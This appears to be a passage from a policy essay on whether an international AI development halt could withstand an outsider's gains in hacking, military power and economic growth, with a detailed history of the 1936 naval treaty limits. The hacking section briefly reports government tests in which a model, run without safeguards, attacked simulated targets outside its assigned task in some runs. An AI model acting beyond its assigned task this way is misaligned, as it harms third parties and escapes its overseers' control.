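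MIRI concedes that members might also abandon the agreement and join the race if they had their own chips and were unsure that the coalition could stop an outsider's project. Gan's model sets a very low threshold for this, because it counts an outsider's temporary lead as a loss in itself.

### Hacking

An outsider would probably first gain a worrying advantage in hacking. Anyone with an AI that finds software flaws can copy it and use it the same day, without building a factory or training an army. In September OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. Under OpenAI's 2025 definition, a model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on them from a general instruction. OpenAI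 had first treated a model as High, one level down, about seven months earlier, in February (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026).

UK AISI tested Astra before its release with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unrequested attack in 29.2% of runs, reaching simulated targets outside its task through software they relied on. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. These rates depend on the models' inclination to attack as well as their skill, so Astra's rate is a minimum for how often it could succeed if it tried, and the difference between the rates doesn't show that Astra is nearly five times as capable.

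An outsider that led in hacking could damage banks and power grids. It could also steal the coalition's frozen models, or corrupt the equipment and chip records that members use to check on each other. A member that no longer trusted these checks might leave the coalition, even if the attacks had done it no other harm.

If the halt began now, members would keep models like Astra and could use them to find and repair flaws before anyone exploited them. Over a few years they might repair most of the flaws these models could find. But the outsider's models would keep improving and could find flaws that the members' models had missed. Running more copies of a frozen model might not help much. In its hacking tests, Kimi K3 never took full control of the target program, even after dozens of attempts.

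The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that rivals can cooperate more easily when defence has the advantage over attack, when they can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, and when being cheated would not ruin them. Hacking does badly on the second condition, because the same AI model can find flaws for people who want to repair them and people who want to exploit them. It is less clear whether attack or defence has the advantage. An attacker needs only one flaw, but a defender can repair a flaw permanently and disconnect its most important systems from outside networks.

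Hacking also gives members an unusually good reason to leave, because resuming AI development would solve the problem by giving them stronger models that could find the flaws first. Retaliation and sanctions against the outsider would keep the halt in place, but they would be slower and less certain.

### What nuclear weapons rule out

Few other military gains seem likely to be decisive against a nuclear-armed member. The political scientist James Fearon argues this in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. He intends the argument to cover everything from today's AI to superintelligence, so it should apply to the systems in between.

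A country with nuclear weapons is very hard to invade if some of those weapons would survive an attack, because it could destroy the invader's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a much smaller population and economy than South Korea or China, but its nuclear weapons protect it from invasion, and the United States' far larger arsenal has not forced it to give them up. An outsider that grew rich through AI would face the same obstacle in attacking a nuclear-armed member of the coalition, unless it could destroy all of the member's nuclear weapons at once or intercept nearly all of those the member launched.

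Better intelligence analysis would help most with the first. AI could combine satellite images, intercepted messages and sonar recordings to locate submarines and mobile missile launchers. But the attacker would have to find all of them and could not rehearse the attack. An attacker with an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 50 hidden launchers would have only a 61% chance of destroying them all. The defender could lower this further with decoys and random movements. Fearon also cites work by the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that perhaps no computer could combine the data well enough.

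Fearon thinks intercepting the missiles would be even harder. A country that feared a perfect missile shield could build missiles that change course unpredictably, send bombs by underwater drone, or smuggle them into the attacker's country in advance. Hacking the systems that carry launch orders would disable them only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the defender's weapons or overthrow its government.

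This protects a nuclear-armed member's survival, but does much less to protect its other interests. Fearon accepts that better AI could help a country take territory from a state without nuclear weapons, or territory of marginal value from a state that has them. Azerbaijan's early use of drones, for instance, helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. An outsider that could target conventional missiles much more accurately might threaten foreign bases and ships, although their owners could protect them by moving and dispersing them.

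South Korea therefore matters more to a halt than its size suggests. The coalition needs its memory-chip makers to help deny chips to outsiders, but South Korea has no nuclear weapons and borders a hostile North Korea. If North Korea stayed outside the halt and made even modest military gains, South Korea might want to resume AI development before Washington or Beijing noticed much difference. The security guarantees that Scher and colleagues would offer new members could lead South Korea to tolerate larger gains before resuming, if it believed them.

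Autonomous weapons would probably arrive more slowly than hacking tools, because someone has to design the drones, build factories to mass-produce them, and train an army to use them. Fearon thinks the largest military gains may go to the country that best reorganises its arms industry, which depends on politics as much as AI. He also guesses that autonomous weapons would favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground and better surveillance makes them easier to hit. By Jervis's tests, this defensive advantage would make cooperation easier. The software that steers a drone takes far less computing than a frontier model, so coalition members could probably improve their own drones under MIRI's limits on training.

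Fearon is more worried that AI will help individuals and small groups make biological weapons. If this happened, a halt might become more popular, since every member would want to shut down an outsider that sold such help. But members might also want stronger AI to design vaccines, and so press for higher limits.

Governments may leave the halt because they believe an outsider has gained an advantage, even if it hasn't. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that stability depends on what leaders expect of a technology, regardless of what it can do. Hendrycks and colleagues assume that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities." Mazarr thinks leaders will see that AI brings gains gradually and unevenly, and he notes that in most reports on Chinese thinking, experts expect no sudden moment of strategic defeat. Those reports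 concern a race in which China is also advancing, and leaders might be less patient if they had stopped while an outsider continued.

### How much of a lead a halt could absorb

Arms control can work even when cheating is possible. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin argued that how much cheating an agreement can tolerate depends on what the cheat would gain. A hundred hidden missiles might be decisive against a country that had given up all its own, but would matter little against one that had kept a thousand.

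MIRI's halt is closer to the second case because members keep their existing AI and chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of about 20 million advanced AI chips worldwide. If an outsider had 10,000 of them, the coalition could run perhaps 2,000 copies of a frozen model of the same size for each copy of the outsider's model. The extra copies should outweigh a modest lead in quality for work such as translating intercepted messages or planning supplies. They would help less with tasks that the frozen model can't do at all, as the hacking tests suggest.

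Destroying chips and factories to slow a breakout would remove the coalition's lead in chips, so a small outsider's few thousand would matter much more. Members would have longer to stop a project, but an indispensable member might want to leave for a smaller gain.

If China stayed outside, the coalition's advantage in numbers would be far smaller, and a coalition of middle powers would have none. But middle powers would also gain little by leaving to develop frontier AI, because they could hardly catch up. They would be more likely to leave as part of a deal with a superpower for access to its AI.

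### Lost business and lost researchers

Economic pressure would build more slowly, and much of it would come from inside the coalition. MIRI expects companies in outsider states to spend less on safety and monitoring and so undercut members' companies, which would then lobby their governments not to join. Outsiders' own companies would lobby too, since they would keep the profits if their AI succeeded and would not have to pay for the damage if it killed everyone. More careful companies might then resist a halt because they feared competing against less careful rivals.

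Small countries would hesitate because helping to watch outsiders would be expensive for them, especially early on, when there would be many outsiders and few members to share the work. Members would also worry about losing researchers to outsiders.

MIRI's main remedy is a set of rewards and penalties. Members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial uses. Rich members would give poorer ones technical help and cover part of their costs, and the United States and China would do much of the monitoring early on, when it costs the most. Former AI developers would get funded jobs in safer research, which would also make them more expensive for outsiders to hire. The coalition would ban imports of AI services from outsiders, on top of the trade sanctions it would use for enforcement.

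An import ban would probably work well against services sold openly. If the coalition included the United States, China and their main trading partners, an outsider's AI company would lose most of its potential customers. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, propose a "cartel" of states and companies that would set common standards for AI. Companies would follow the standards partly for a similar reason, to avoid losing access to the most lucrative markets.

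The ban would work much less well on ordinary goods. If an outsider used better AI to design a medicine or a machine part, customs officers could not tell, so the coalition would have to ban the outsider's goods in general or let them in. The ban also would not stop the outsider from undercutting members' companies in countries that had not joined.

A ban on buying outsiders' AI would also have economic costs for coalition members. Forethought argues that AI companies may capture only a small part of the wealth AI creates, with much of the rest going to the owners of factories, expertise and trusted brands. If so, members' manufacturers would benefit from buying an outsider's AI, and the ban would deny them that benefit to protect members' AI companies. Some of the strongest opposition to the ban might therefore come from the coalition's own industries.

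Chip denial would do more than an import ban to limit the problem. MIRI expects that outsiders with few chips could not run even existing top models at competitive prices. By Byrnes's low estimate, 10,000 chips could run 50,000 human-level systems, but even these would add less than 0.2% to a workforce of 30 million. If each system did the work of ten people, they would add about 1.7%, which would matter to the outsider but would hardly force the United States to leave the halt.

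### Growth forecasts and measured effects

The more that better AI would add to economic growth, the more members would lose by staying in the halt. Forecasts of this growth vary enormously. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given labour and capital, by at most 0.66% over ten years. Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023 that widespread use of AI could raise American productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year for a decade. At the high end, Forethought imagines that superintelligence could leave the United States producing 99% of the world's output.

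The effects so far are closer to the modest forecasts. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of surveyed companies reported any effect of AI on their earnings, the same share as a year earlier, although the share of large companies putting AI agents into wide use rose from 27% to 40% over that year.

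This suggests that an outsider with a better model would not quickly pull ahead. Mazarr makes a similar point about research and manufacturing, where people still have to test discoveries or produce goods. The figures also suggest that members could gain a good deal by using existing AI more widely, which a halt would not prevent. But the figures are about companies learning to use models that were changing every few months. Future models might need less reorganisation, particularly if they could do whole jobs.

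Slow gains can also accumulate during a halt that lasts decades. The table shows how much larger an outsider's economy would be if better AI added a constant amount to its annual growth.

| Extra growth a year | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
| 1.5 points | 8% | 16% | 35% |
| 5 points | 28% | 63% | 165% |

The first row is slightly above Acemoglu's estimate and the second matches Goldman Sachs's. Both forecasts cover all AI, and members would still gain from existing AI, so an outsider's advantage over members should be smaller. Even if an outsider grew the full 1.5 percentage points a year faster for 20 years, its share of world output would rise from 2% to about 2.7%. A superpower would have little reason to leave over that, though a neighbour competing in the same industries might.

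The last row would be much harder to tolerate, but AI that added five points a year would probably have to do a large share of the work people now do. The economic threshold would then be well above today's AI, though not necessarily close to superintelligence. Growth like that in Forethought's scenario would need something close to superintelligence, which the original condition would already cover.

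### The battleship limits of 1936

The United States, Britain and France had to decide how much of an advantage they would let Japan gain as an outsider after it walked out of naval treaty negotiations in January 1936. They signed the Second London Naval Treaty without Japan on 25 March. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the walkout caused little alarm because American and British leaders were convinced they could win any arms race that followed.

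The treaty limited battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns, but it included ways to loosen these limits. Under the text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, the gun limit would rise to 16 inches if Japan or any other signatory of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty had not accepted 14 inches by 1 April 1937. Article 25 allowed members to exceed the size limits if an outsider authorised, built or acquired a ship that broke them, but only as far as their security required and only after three months of consultation.

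By January 1937, Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union had also agreed to a 14-inch limit on guns, with an exception for two Soviet ships, according to the State Department's *500.A15A5/851a*. Japan, the last major holdout, declined on 27 March, as the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told Parliament (Hansard, *HC Deb 07 April 1937 vol 322 cc169-70*, 1937). Japan's refusal was enough to raise the limit, without any evidence about Japanese ships.

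The change in 1938 rested on suspicion. Foreign naval attachés in Tokyo expected Japan to build one or more battleships of up to 50,000 tons, according to a December 1936 telegram, the State Department's *500.A15A5/846*. On 5 February 1938, the three members told Japan that they would resume their freedom of action unless it gave explicit assurances. Two days later, Eden cited "persistent and cumulative reports" that Japan was building or planning oversized ships, as recorded in Hansard's *HC Deb 07 February 1938 vol 331 cc646-8* (1938). Japan refused on 12 February, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 14 February 1938 vol 331 c1515* (1938). A New Zealand newspaper report, Papers Past's *DETAILS REFUSED*, predicted that the United States would go ahead whatever Britain and France decided.

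The members disagreed about how much proof they needed. Johnson reported to Washington in *500.A15A5 Construction/124* that France had been unable to confirm the Japanese construction and was worried about the consequences of a first departure from the treaty. The American secretary of state, Cordell Hull, wanted to proceed. In *500.A15A5 Construction/127*, Hull (1938) admitted that there was "no completely convincing evidence" that Japan had violated the limits, but argued that its refusal to give information was itself affecting American security. Later in March, he proposed in *500.A15A5 Construction/133* telling the other members that Japan's silence left them no choice but to accept the reports. He added that the United States might act alone if the talks dragged on.

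The United States and Britain invoked Article 25 at the end of March. France would not do so unless another European power exceeded 35,000 tons, according to Papers Past's *NAVY STRENGTH*. On 30 June all three signed a protocol that raised the limit to 45,000 tons. The British navy minister told Parliament that this was more than Britain wanted but the lowest figure the members could agree on, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 30 June 1938 vol 337 cc2130-2* (1938). Britain would stay at 40,000 tons for the time being. Germany signed a similar protocol with Britain that day, and Italy joined the main one in December, according to the UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938).

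The suspicion was correct. Japan had begun building the *Yamato* in November 1937, and the finished ship was far outside even the new limits.

| | Displacement | Largest guns |
|---|---|---|
| Limit agreed in March 1936 | 35,000 tons | 14 inches |
| Limit from April 1937 | 35,000 tons | 16 inches |
| Limit from June 1938 | 45,000 tons | 16 inches |
| The *Yamato* as built | about 64,000 tons | 18.1 inches |

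The members never learned how far they had fallen behind while the limits were in force. In October 1942, ten months after the *Yamato* entered service, American naval intelligence still put it at 35,000 tons with 16-inch guns, according to NavWeaps. The attachés in Tokyo had made a more accurate estimate six years earlier.

Two countries with much larger navies than Japan's thus loosened a limit because of a few ships they had not seen, though those ships were not about to make them lose a war. As the threshold argument implies, the most impatient of the indispensable members largely set the pace, despite France's doubts. An AI outsider would probably give members the same reason for suspicion. Japan's navy argued that publishing its plans would endanger its security, and a government with a few thousand chips and stronger rivals could make the same argument against admitting inspectors.

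The treaty still survived, because Article 25 let members depart from one limit if they consulted each other first. They raised the tonnage limit by 29% and kept the gun limit. A halt could include a similar clause. If an outsider pulled ahead in hacking, for example, members might jointly approve one stronger model, under inspection, to find and repair software flaws, while keeping the other limits.

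Such a clause would be riskier for AI than it was for battleships. A 45,000-ton ship was no more dangerous to its owner than a 35,000-ton one, but a higher limit on AI would take the coalition closer to superintelligence and give outsiders a better model to steal. Battleships also took years to build, so a three-month consultation did the members little harm. An outsider that already had a strong model might use its new hacking tools during those three months.
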